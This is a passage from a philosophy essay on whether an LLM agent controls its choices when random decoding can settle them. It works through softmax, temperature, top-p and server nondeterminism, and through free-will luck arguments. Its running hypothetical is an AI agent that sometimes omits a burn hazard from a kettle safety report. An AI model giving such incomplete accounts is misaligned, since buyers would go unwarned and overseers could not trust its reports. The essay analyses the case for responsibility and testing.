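Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, agrees with them about the example but keeps proportionality as a virtue that causal claims can have in degrees. He illustrates this with Stephen Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at anything red and has pecked at a scarlet target. The claim that it pecked because the target had some colour or other is false, since it would not have pecked at a green target. "Because it was scarlet" is less informative than "because it was red", since it leaves out the other shades of red that would also have made the pigeon peck. Woodward thinks this omission makes the claim worse but not false.

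Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, adds that one can repair the omission without changing the cause. If a 32-pound picture falls from a hook that holds 20 pounds, one can cite the exact weight and add the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. Woodward accepts this in his reply and compares the case with a gas whose pressure one can explain without tracking its molecules. The extra detail is unnecessary, though there may be nothing wrong with giving it.

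On this more relaxed view, the four votes and the product manager's keystrokes remain causes of the misleading report. The company's role is still distinct from theirs, because different counterfactuals are true of it. Without the company's decision there would have been no misleading report, but there might well have been one without this particular set of votes or this particular manager. Szigeti mentions Woodward's view and Shapiro and Sober's in a footnote but does not answer them. To avoid the problem this way, List and Menzies would have to give up the claim that a realisation-insensitive higher-level state stops its realisers from being causes at all.

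The members do lose control over the outcome, but only control they never had. A deputy stood ready to act in the product manager's place, so it was never up to her whether a misleading report went out, and in Szigeti's sense she never controlled that outcome. But by filing the report she helped to mislead the buyers, and people ordinarily blame accomplices for that kind of thing. Pettit's division between what the company controls and what she controls still holds, and the company's judgment is now among the causes.

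### Without the judgment, no action

Jackson and Pettit's three conditions concern only what happens when the higher-level fact is present. Suppose the kettle company's standard report form has no space for overheating, and nobody ever adds one. The committee then votes to conceal the defect. Its decision can be realised in many ways, each of which leads somebody to file a report that omits the overheating, and somebody does. The decision therefore meets the three conditions and programs for the omission. But the report would have omitted the overheating even if the committee had voted for full disclosure, so the decision made no difference. Pettit already relied on this negative counterfactual in his best answer to the crime profile, when he asked what the staff would have done after the opposite vote. List and Menzies make it part of their definition of difference-making.

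An engineer could ask the same question about the agent that drafts the safety report, though not in quite the terms List and Menzies use. The agent judged the fault serious in all 100 runs and disclosed it in 90, so the positive counterfactual, which allows no exceptions, is strictly false. List and Menzies consider only deterministic causes, but they remark that their account extends easily to probabilistic ones. Kinney and Lombrozo observe in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that Woodward, too, says far less about systems that are not deterministic. A natural extension is to compare how often the agent discloses the fault when it has judged the fault serious with how often it does so when it has not.

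The engineer would have to change the agent's judgment without changing the test records, perhaps by editing its working notes, because different records could affect the report directly. Suppose the engineer edits the notes to describe the fault as trivial. If the agent now discloses the fault in 5 runs out of 100, its judgment makes a large difference to what it does. If it still discloses the fault in 90, its judgment makes no difference, and the agent would fail the control condition no matter how reliably it told buyers the truth.

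## How chance enters a language model's choices

After noting that the fault is serious, the kettle agent still has to write the report one token at a time, and chance can enter at every token. Its effect on what the agent does depends on the model's scores, the decoding settings and how the surrounding software reads the finished text.

### From scores to a draw

The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, it turns the whole prompt into a list of numbers, h, and compares h with a learned list, wᵢ, for each token i. The score is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a learned constant. Both wᵢ and bᵢ are part of the model's fixed weights, but h changes with the prompt, so the same token can score high after one prompt and low after another.

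Scores can be negative and need not add up to one, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores before the conversion, which concentrates probability on the top token, and a high temperature narrows the gaps.

Suppose the agent's next token decides whether the report mentions the overheating. Only two tokens are serious candidates, and the model scores disclosing at 4 and omitting at 1. At temperature T, the probability of disclosing depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 3, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−3/T)).

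| Decoding setting | Disclose | Omit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 |

To pick a token, the decoder takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random. At temperature 1, the agent discloses the defect if the number is below 0.953 and otherwise omits it, which happens in about 5 runs out of 100. At temperature 0.5, it omits the defect about once in 400 runs. The engineer's original result, 10 omissions in 100 runs, would fit a gap of about 2.2 at temperature 1.

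Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The softmax formula is undefined at T = 0, so software that offers "temperature zero" usually switches to greedy decoding. Top-p sampling still draws at random, but from a shorter list. It keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. At temperature 1, disclosing the defect has a probability of at least 0.9, so top-p at 0.9 removes the option of omitting it. At temperature 2, disclosing has a probability of only 0.818, so top-p keeps both tokens and the agent still omits the defect in 18% of runs.

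With the same weights and prompt, the omission rate can be anywhere from zero to 18%, depending on which ordinary settings are used. The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, usually picks those settings rather than the agent, though some providers now set them instead. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the temperature and top-p values that a user sends have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) cites documentation of the same behavior in Google's Gemini models from 3.6 Flash onward.

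Premise C2 of the argument from chance is that random draws settle whether the agent discloses the defect. This is true of any single run with sampling switched on. But the scores and settings determine what share of the possible draws leads to each option, and in the example the shares are very uneven.

### Choice probability

Treating the choice as a single token is a simplification. A real report could mention the overheating anywhere and in many different wordings, and any particular report is very improbable. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A 200-token report in which every token had a probability of 0.9 would have a probability below one in a billion. The agent could still be almost certain to disclose the overheating, because many possible reports mention it and their probabilities add up.

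The useful quantity is therefore the choice probability, the total probability of all the texts that amount to the same action:

P(action a | context c) = Σ P(text y | context c), summed over every y for which Parse(y) = a

Parse(y) is the action that the software extracts from text y. Whether two actions count as the same depends on the question being asked. If two reports warn of overheating in different words, the tool calls that file them also differ, but both count as disclosures when the question is about blame.

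Greedy decoding can lead an agent to a different action from the one it takes most often when sampling. Suppose the agent could open the crucial paragraph with any of six tokens. Five of them lead it to disclose a defect and have a probability of 0.15 each, while the sixth leads it to omit the defect and has a probability of 0.25. At temperature 1, the agent discloses the defect in 75% of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts this to 64%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the agent omits the defect every time. A low temperature favours the most probable next token, which may not lead to the most probable action. An operator who turns off sampling to make an agent dependable may therefore make it always choose an option that it would otherwise choose in a minority of runs.

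Nobody can list all the possible texts, so people estimate the probability of a choice by running the agent repeatedly and counting how often it makes that choice. The engineer's 90 disclosures in 100 runs are compatible with a true probability between about 0.83 and 0.94.

### How one token redirects an agent

Hydari and Iqbal separate variation in wording from variation in action. Two replies to a customer may differ in every sentence but have the same effect, while two database queries that differ by one word may return different people, as when one selects active accounts and the other selects active and pending ones. Two runs of their customer-support agent can diverge at a single token if one draw leads the agent to look up the order and the other leads it to hand over the case. The two actions return different results, which go into the next prompt in each run, so the runs have different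 probabilities from then on even if no later draw is unusual.

The kettle agent could go wrong in this way before it makes any judgment. Suppose that in the first round it opens the test records with probability 0.95 and otherwise copies last year's report and never learns of the fault. If it discloses the fault with probability 0.953 once it has seen the records, the overall disclosure rate is 0.95 × 0.953, or about 0.905. Someone who only counted filed reports would see disclosure in roughly 90 of 100 runs, as the engineer did. Yet in about half of the omissions, the agent would have lacked information rather than control, because it would not have known about the overheating. The engineer can rule this out only because the working notes record the same judgment in every run.

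Token sampling is only one source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal classify the sources by where they enter, and most are unrelated to decoding.

| Where variation enters | What it could mean for the kettle agent | What would hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A draw picks a different token | Greedy decoding or a fixed seed |
| Computation on the server | Rounding shifts the scores slightly | Control over the hardware and how the server groups requests |
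| Building the prompt | A search retrieves different test records | A saved copy of the prompt |
| Parsing and control software | A timeout triggers a second attempt | Fixed rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | A colleague edits the records between runs | Recorded tool results |

### Repeating a run exactly

The draw in the first row uses a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed and always yields the same sequence from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same weights, prompt, decoder and seed produce identical text, provided that equal prompts give exactly equal scores. The copies compute the same probabilities and receive the same pseudo-random number, so they pick the same token. Their texts are still identical, so the same reasoning applies to the next token. Under these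 conditions, if the engineer reuses the seed of a run in which the agent omitted the defect, the agent will omit it again, at any temperature.

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same text twice, because on shared servers the same prompt often doesn't produce equal scores each time. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Computing one token's score involves a huge number of such additions.

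A language model's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at the same time. The server processes requests together in batches, which grow when traffic is heavy. When the batch grows, the server divides up its additions differently, which changes the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the cause of the varying results. The paper rejects the common explanation that they come from the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time.

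Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was only in wording. After engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

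In a separate speed test, the repair raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar repair, which also makes sampled runs repeatable if the user supplies a seed. Engineers have since found faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) describes one that handles between 15% and 324% more work than servers using the batch-independent arithmetic.

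Rounding matters most when two tokens have similar probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran several small models 50 times, varying the other prompts in the batch, and tracked the probability of each token. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This pattern follows from softmax. At temperature 1, widening the gap between two tokens' scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525 but raises 0.953 only to 0.957. Rounding would therefore be very unlikely to directly reverse the kettle agent's gap of 3.

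A tiny numerical difference could still change an agent's choice indirectly, because the agent writes notes before it decides, and a long stretch of notes is likely to contain some near-ties between possible next words. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested small reasoning models, which write long chains of working, with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one case, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point on another. With the common 16-bit number format, over 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups, against 2.2% with the more precise 32-bit format. The same model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems also varied across the set-ups, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage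 points.

### How often repeated runs differ in action

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much of this variation reaches an agent's actions. Six models were given 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and each model ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model or its server. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The sequences of tools were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the details passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

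In that experiment, variation in the choice of tools predicted failure, but variation in the details, which Yagubyan calls benign, didn't. Variation in the details would not be benign for the kettle agent, which files its report with the same tool whether it discloses the defect or omits it. Only the text it passes to the tool differs, so a monitor that compared only the names of tools would count all 100 runs as identical.

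Turning off sampling reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. At temperature 0.7, the agents produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. In a smaller test at temperature zero, with five runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced the same sequence every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 distinct sequences and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact figures will be out of date. Mehta also found that Gemini behaved almost deterministically at temperature 0.7 until he set top-p as well, which suggests that the settings an operator requests may not be the ones the server applies.

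Counting whole sequences exaggerates the disagreement in one respect, because once two runs diverge, they face different situations and have different reasons to act. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing only actions taken from equivalent states. Its score at each state is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action, which on average equals Σ P(a)², the sum of the squared choice probabilities. For an agent that discloses in 90% of runs, the average score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so two runs would disagree 18% of the time.

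In one household task, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of its ten runs began by looking around, and five went straight to a countertop. The first move looked like a coin toss, but it didn't affect the outcome, because all ten runs later converged on the same steps and finished the task. The corresponding test for the kettle agent would start every run from the same notes and test records, then count how many of the filed reports warn the buyers.

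## Whether chance in decoding defeats control

According to premise C3 of the argument from chance, an agent cannot choose on the basis of its value judgments if random draws settle which option it takes. Philosophers argued over nearly the same claim long before language models existed, because some think that free will requires decisions that the past does not determine. Those who also think that people have free will are called libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics. Their critics reply that an undetermined decision is a matter of luck, which nobody controls.

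### Replaying a decision

Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will, gave this criticism its best-known form in 2000. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and neither the past nor the laws of nature determine what she will do. She lies. Suppose that God then replays events a thousand times from the exact state the universe was in just before her decision. Alice will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others, and the share of lies will settle towards some figure. In the passage reproduced in Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012), she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. The original decision was no different from the replays, so it seems to have been a matter of chance too.

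Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows.

- R1. If Alice's decision is undetermined, the share of lies would almost certainly converge on a definite number as the replays increase.
- R2. If it would converge, her lying had a definite objective probability just before she decided.
- R3. An act that has a definite objective probability at a given time is not free at that time.
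- R4. So if Alice's decision is undetermined, it is not free.

Most critics attack R3, but Buchak attacks R1. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if each trial has the same fixed probability, and that is what he needs to prove. In his story, Alice could lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 for ever. Pruss (2022) likewise lists three patterns observers might see: a share that settles somewhere between 0 and 1, the same choice every time, or a share that keeps changing.

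Nobody can run this experiment on Alice, but an engineer can run a close version of it on the kettle agent. They save the prompt, including the notes in which the agent judged the fault serious, and restart the agent from that point as often as necessary. Buchak's reply doesn't work here, because the decoder draws each token according to probabilities the model computes. The agent's choice therefore has a definite probability by construction, which was 0.953 for disclosure in the earlier example at temperature 1. So R1 and R2 hold for the agent, and only R3 remains open to dispute.

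God's replays reset everything, but the engineer changes the seed of the pseudo-random number generator between runs, and only because of this does the omission rate settle near 4.7%. If the generator were reset too, an agent on a server with repeatable arithmetic would do the same thing every time, which is the second of Pruss's three results. So an agent that samples its tokens need not be undetermined in van Inwagen's sense. It is lucky or unlucky because the result depended on a number that has nothing to do with kettles.

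*The luck problem for compatibilists* argues that luck of this kind is also a problem for compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a fully determined world. Their version is less serious taken by itself, but many people assumed they had avoided the problem altogether. The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates it with Bob, who has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game. A gambler offers him fifty dollars to do it two minutes late. In one determined world, Bob decides to cheat. In another, a slightly stronger wind brings him the smell of food, his mood lifts a little and he tosses the coin on time. The smell gives Bob no reason to be honest, just as the seed gives the agent no reason to warn buyers. Fixing the seed would make the agent's behaviour repeatable, but it would still be luck that the engineer had fixed that seed and not another.

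### Trying and succeeding

In Mele's original version of the story, Bob's decision is undetermined. He judges it best to toss the coin on time, but given exactly the same past, he could either do so or cheat. Mele asks whether the decision is any more up to Bob than the next output, 7 or 11, is up to a random number generator. He means this as a problem to solve rather than a refutation of free will, and compares it to asking religious believers why a perfect God would allow suffering. A good answer would identify something Bob contributes that the generator does not.

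Robert Kane, in *Free Will*, answers that when a person tries to do something and succeeds, the success is still theirs even if chance could have made them fail. He gives the example of a husband who, while arguing with his wife, swings his arm down on her favourite glass table, intending to break it. Undetermined events in his nerves leave it open whether the blow will be hard enough, and the table breaks. "Chance did it, not me" would be a poor excuse, because he was trying to break the table and he succeeded.

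If an agent can try at all, Kane's reply covers the runs in which the kettle agent judges that buyers should know about the fault and then tells them. The runs in which it omits the fault are more like two other cases Kane describes, in which a golfer misses a three-foot putt because of a nervous twitch and Kane himself presses the button for coffee with cream when he meant to have it without. Both are actions, and both people could have done otherwise, but neither did what he did voluntarily. People can still be to blame for such failures. An assassin who misses the prime minister and kills an aide is to blame for that death because he was trying to kill somebody. The agent's omission is closer to the wrong coffee because, judging by its notes, it was not aiming at anything bad.

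Some omissions, however, might have a motive behind them. Kane describes a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting and is torn between stopping to help and going on. In his view, she is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* objects that it hardly seems rational to try to make two obviously incompatible choices. It also objects that the husband is responsible for breaking the table only if his effort to break it was itself free, so Kane still has to explain what makes the effort free.

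Both objections damage Kane's theory, but his contrast between a slip and a divided will is still useful. Suppose the agent's prompt mentions that the manufacturer hopes the report will help sales. The engineer can delete that remark and rerun the task. If the omissions disappear, the agent was responding to the manufacturer's wish, much as the businesswoman would be responding to her ambition if she went on. People ordinarily blame someone who gives in to a consideration like that. If the omissions continue at the same rate, they look more like slips.

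Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* presents a version of the luck argument that almost describes a decoder. In his example, scientists secretly implant a device in Clara's head that, when active, scrambles the signals in the pathways she uses to deliberate and makes her possible decisions equally probable. Her decision is then surely not up to her. But suppose that when the device is off, her own undetermined deliberation also happens to give each decision a probability of one half. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain why this decision is any more up to her. He adds that uneven odds would not help, because the question is whether the result is up to her once the odds are set.

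The same is true of the kettle agent, because once the odds are set, nothing further about the agent determines whether it discloses or omits. If control meant the power to determine the outcome at that point, the agent would lack it whenever it sampled. The control condition instead requires that the agent be able to choose on the basis of its value judgments, and a judgment can guide a choice by setting the odds. A decoder at temperature 1 can preserve this link between judgment and act, because it draws from the odds that the model computed from its notes and the test records. Clara's implant breaks the link by replacing whatever odds her deliberation would have produced.

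### Sampling and authorship

Keshet would deny that the agent has any judgments to link. He argues that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", the ability to answer for one's actions, justify them or repudiate them. Someone who injures a bystander during a seizure is not exercising this ability. Keshet thinks such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and ownership of one's actions, and that models lack both. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is informative to its users but means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet takes commitment-bearing agency to be the free will that matters for responsibility.

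Sampling has only a supporting role in this argument. Keshet wants to stop readers from mistaking varied outputs for choices, and he is right that an agent isn't choosing among answers just because it gives different ones on different runs. A thermostat that occasionally failed, at random, to respond to its reading would be no freer and would have no more control over the room's temperature.

Keshet's stronger conclusion, that models have no control relevant to responsibility, depends on his other premises. He says that statistical correlations govern what models do, "rather than reasons-responsive control". This assumes that the two exclude each other, but a model might respond to reasons through learned statistics, as people do through nerve impulses. The engineer's test of editing the agent's notes would show whether the agent responds to reasons. Keshet could accept that it does and still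 deny that the notes mean anything to it, but his case would then rest entirely on intrinsic intentionality.

The blogger Duffy takes the opposite view in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?* Duffy thinks models have about as much free will as people, because genes, environment and randomness determine what people do, and weights, context and randomness determine what models do. Duffy also observes that a good argument is more likely to persuade a model than a bad one, but offers no measurements. The comparison is too loose to show that models have free will, but it does make it hard to rule out their having it because of randomness alone, since the same objection might apply to people.

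Keshet also writes that "sampling is not used during training", only when the finished model generates text. That is true of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each token of existing text from the real tokens before it, but he is wrong about reinforcement learning. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning to turn the resulting model into an assistant or a reasoning model, and Keshet explicitly extends his argument to reasoning models. During this stage, the model samples outputs, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. LMSYS developed its repeatable sampling partly for reinforcement learning.

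One common training method depends on the variation that sampling supplies. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the procedure compares each output's score with the group's average. Suppose the kettle agent writes eight reports, and a grader gives 1 point to each of the six that disclose the fault and 0 to the two that omit it. The average is 0.75, so each disclosure is 0.25 above it and each omission is 0.75 below. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make disclosure more probable. If all eight reports had disclosed the fault, every score would equal the average and the agent would learn nothing from them.

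Sampling during training doesn't make a model the author of its outputs, so Keshet's conclusion could survive the correction. But the odds now reflect how graders scored what the model itself did, as well as patterns in text that people wrote. This brings the model a little closer to Mele's picture of human beings. In *Decision Making*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Mele imagines a tiny roulette wheel in a person's head, with a thousand slots that represent possible decisions. The person's beliefs, desires, habits and reasoning determine how many slots each decision gets. People change the wheel by learning from their mistakes and working on their faults, so they can be partly responsible for their own odds.

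This raises the question of how anyone could be responsible for their earliest decisions, before they had done anything to shape their odds of choosing one way or another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele replies that small children make those decisions and are only slightly responsible for them, and that responsibility builds up over a lifetime. During training, a model's past outputs also change its present odds, but developers decide what to reward, and the model doesn't set out to improve itself. It is therefore much less responsible for its odds than an adult is in Mele's account.

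### Possibility at two levels

Removing randomness to escape the luck argument invites the opposite objection. List holds that free will requires alternative possibilities, yet an agent with greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic can do only one thing from any exact state. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. At the lower level, the possible actions are those the system can take given the exact state of its circuits. At the level of agency, they are those it can take given its beliefs and aims, which are compatible with many different circuit states.

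For example, the description "the agent has judged the fault serious and is about to write the report" fits many prompts, since the notes could word the judgment in many ways. A greedy agent might disclose the fault after most of these prompts and omit it after a few. Given only the judgment, both actions are possible, even though each exact prompt leads to only one. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the level of agency, which is the level that matters for choice.

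An agent with open options can still be predictable. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he won't order one at a restaurant, but he still chooses what to order. He reads Martin Luther's reported words to the church authorities, "Here I stand; I can do no other", similarly. In List's view, Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values.

List writes about determinism and does not discuss random decoding, but part of his argument extends easily to it. If determinism among the circuits doesn't settle what an agent can do, neither does chance among them. A random choice between "overheated" and "became too hot" changes the text but not the description of what the agent believes, wants and does.

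A draw that selects between disclosure and omission is different, because its effect appears at the level of agency. With the same judgment, the agent discloses the information on some runs and omits it on others. This fits List's requirement of alternative possibilities, since both options are plainly open. But he also requires that the agent's beliefs, desires and other intentional states make the difference to what it does, and the argument about levels does not show that they do. His restaurant example shows that an option can be open without the agent ever taking it, so the kettle agent doesn't need a 4.7% omission rate to have a choice.

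### Three cases

Chance can affect the wording of the report, cause a rare lapse or split the action evenly. In each case, it matters for control whether the agent's judgment more or less ensures the act, in Pettit's phrase, and whether the judgment makes a difference to the act. The engineer tests whether it makes a difference by editing the notes as before. The even split has two versions, and the rates below are invented for illustration.

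| Case | Disclosure rate when the notes call the fault serious | Disclosure rate when they call it trivial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording varies | Almost 1 | 0.05 | About 0.95 |
| Rare lapse | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.903 |
| Even split, judgment matters | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Even split, judgment idle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column is simple to interpret if the choice is a single draw. With a disclosure probability of 0.953, the agent discloses the fault whenever the random number is below 0.953. With the edited notes, it does so only when the number is below 0.05. In 90.3% of runs the number falls between the two, and the agent discloses the fault if it judges the fault serious and omits it otherwise. In 5% of runs it would disclose the fault whatever the notes said, and in the remaining 4.7% it would always omit it.

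When chance affects only the wording, the agent's control is secure. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "bitwise determinism" (identical output every time) from "semantic stability" (the same meaning or outcome every time). Here the agent has semantic stability without bitwise determinism. Jackson and Pettit's conditions for program explanation also hold, because the agent's judgment could lead to any of a vast number of reports, and nearly all of them contain the warning, including the one it files. Premise C2 is false in this case, since the draws settle which words the agent uses but not whether it discloses the defect.

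The rare lapse is harder to classify. Boiling water almost never fails to crack the flask, whereas this agent fails about once in 21 runs. A sensible threshold for "more or less" would depend on the stakes. A 4.7% failure rate might be good enough for remembering to thank a customer, but it is poor when a fault could burn people. The second test gives a clearer answer, because the judgment makes the difference in nine runs out of ten. When such an agent warns buyers because it judged the fault serious, it has acted on its judgment, even though it had a small chance of failing. The same is true of Kane's husband.

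In the runs where the agent omits the fault, its judgment made no difference. A golfer who nearly always holes a three-foot putt still has the ability to do so after one miss. Similarly, in de Haan's terms, the agent keeps the general ability to act on its judgments but arguably lacked the specific ability in that run. This would excuse the particular omission without exempting the agent from blame altogether. Anyone who still blames it for the omission would have to point to something other than the random draw, such as a failure to check the report.

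With an even split, the two tests can give different results. In the third row, the judgment makes disclosure ten times as likely but comes nowhere near ensuring it. The agent is like someone lifting a weight they can manage only half the time. A success is still theirs, but they have little control over whether they succeed. In the fourth row, the judgment has no effect. The draws alone determine whether the agent discloses, so it fails the control condition even in the runs where it warns the buyers.

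An even or nearly even split can also have different causes. If one agent's model gives both options the same score, the split is even at every temperature. If a second agent's model scores them 4 and 1, as in the earlier example, the operator could lower the probability of disclosure to 0.525 by raising the temperature to 30, far outside the normal range. Returning the temperature to 1 would restore the second agent's probability to 0.953 but leave the first agent's at 0.5. The second agent is in much the same position as Clara, because the setting has removed most of the effect of a clear preference.

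An even split is sometimes harmless. Mele says that a walker who sees no reason to prefer either path should be content with a wheel that gives each a 50% chance. The same wheel would be dangerous if the walker knew that one path was much better. The kettle agent can safely leave it to chance whether the warning goes on page two or page three.

C3 is therefore false as a general claim. A random draw can settle which option an agent takes in a given run even when the agent's judgment largely determines how likely each option is. The argument from chance succeeds against an agent whose judgments do not affect these probabilities, but it weakens the more they do.

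### One report and a hundred reports

Suppose the manufacturer uses the agent to write reports on 100 products, each with a serious fault, and the agent discloses each fault with probability 0.953. The expected number of omissions is about five. The chance that all 100 reports disclose their faults is 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 0.8%, so the chance of at least one omission is about 99%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the disclosure rate to about 0.9975, which still leaves a 22% chance of at least one omission.

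Program explanation fits the manufacturer's policy better than it fits any single omission. Nearly all the ways the 100 draws could fall include at least one omission. By adopting the policy, the manufacturer more or less ensures that some buyers will get no warning, although nobody can tell in advance which ones.

The agent writing the 37th report, by contrast, typically has no memory of the other reports and no idea of its own failure rate. Duffy leans towards holding the particular instance responsible rather than the whole model, partly because models have little or no memory between conversations. Duffy compares blaming one instance for another's actions to blaming a person for what their counterpart did in another branch of a quantum multiverse. On this view, each instance might be responsible for its own report, but none of them chose the policy.

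The calculation assumes that the agent has the same chance of disclosing the fault for every product. An average near 95% could also come from an agent that always discloses the fault for 95 products and always omits it for the other five. The engineer can tell these cases apart by rerunning the reports that omitted the fault. About 95% of the new reports will disclose it if the omissions were due to chance, but none will if the agent always omits it for those products. Van Inwagen designed his replays to make every undetermined choice look like chance, but replaying a model's choices can also show that an omission was not due to chance.

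Not knowing about the omissions is a weak excuse for a manufacturer that hardly tested the agent. Joshi and colleagues argue that testing a model once per prompt with deterministic decoding underestimates rare dangerous outputs, which often appear only over many samples. When the disclosure rate is 0.953, ten sampled runs still have a 62% chance of showing no omission. The manufacturer would need a little over 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

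### Checking the draft and setting the temperature

An agent can compare each draft with its notes before filing it. If it catches 90% of the omissions this way, the omission rate falls from 4.7% to 0.47%, and the chance of at least one omission in 100 reports falls from 99% to about 38%. The check gives the agent's judgment a second opportunity to take effect, as a backup or a reviewer does in a company.

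The two stages may also not be independent, a weakness they share with a company's backups. The same weights produce both the draft and the check, so whatever led the agent to leave out the overheating may also lead it to find nothing wrong with the draft. The engineer would have to measure how many omissions the check catches, instead of assuming that it fails as rarely as the first stage.

The timing of the check also matters. Kane suggests that people are responsible for their efforts partly because they endorse the resulting choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that responsibility for an action cannot depend on endorsing its results later. This objection doesn't apply to a check before filing, because the act in question is the filing, which the agent has not yet done. A check after filing can lead the agent to send a correction, which may limit the harm, but it cannot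 give the agent control over what it has already done.

Checking also affects how to judge the omissions that remain. If the agent notes that the draft leaves out the overheating and files it anyway, one unlucky token in the draft no longer explains the omission. If it had the time and tools to check but didn't use them, Pettit's reply to companies that don't monitor their staff applies to it too. But if the software files the first draft automatically, the agent never had a chance to check, and the people who built the software are responsible for not providing one.

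The operator may also be responsible for the temperature setting. Unlike Mele's adults, who have helped to shape their own odds, an agent does not normally choose its decoding settings. If the operator raises the temperature from 1 to 2, the omission rate in the earlier example rises from 4.7% to 18%, or about 13 more omissions per 100 reports. The operator is responsible for that increase, even if nobody can tell which omissions the change caused. If the provider fixes the temperature, the provider is responsible instead, but an operator who knows the resulting failure rate still decides whether to use the agent for safety reports.

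This need not relieve the agent of responsibility. At temperature 2, its judgment could still make a large difference to what it does. The operator can control the failure rate while the agent controls its report, just as the company and the product manager both have control. At temperature 30, the operator has left the agent with almost no control, much as someone who spikes a driver's drink takes away the driver's control. An agent that started other agents and chose their temperature would have the same responsibility towards them as an operator, provided it understood what the setting does.

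## What prompt changes do to models' choices

Rewording a request can change how likely a model is to disclose information, just as changing the temperature setting can. In the kettle example, which uses invented figures, a neutral rewording raised omissions from 10 to 25 in 100 runs. Experiments on real models have found effects ranging from almost none to nearly total, depending largely on what the experimenters changed.

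### Five kinds of change

Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" for changes that have little in common. For the kettle agent, they might look like this.

| What changes | Example | Should the agent's choice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "Put together the safety write-up" replaces "write the safety report" | No |
| Framing or viewpoint | "6% of kettles failed" replaces "94% of kettles passed" | Usually not |
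| Reasons or evidence | A note says the thermometer was broken | Yes, if the note is credible |
| Role | The prompt makes the agent the company's safety officer | Sometimes, since roles carry duties |
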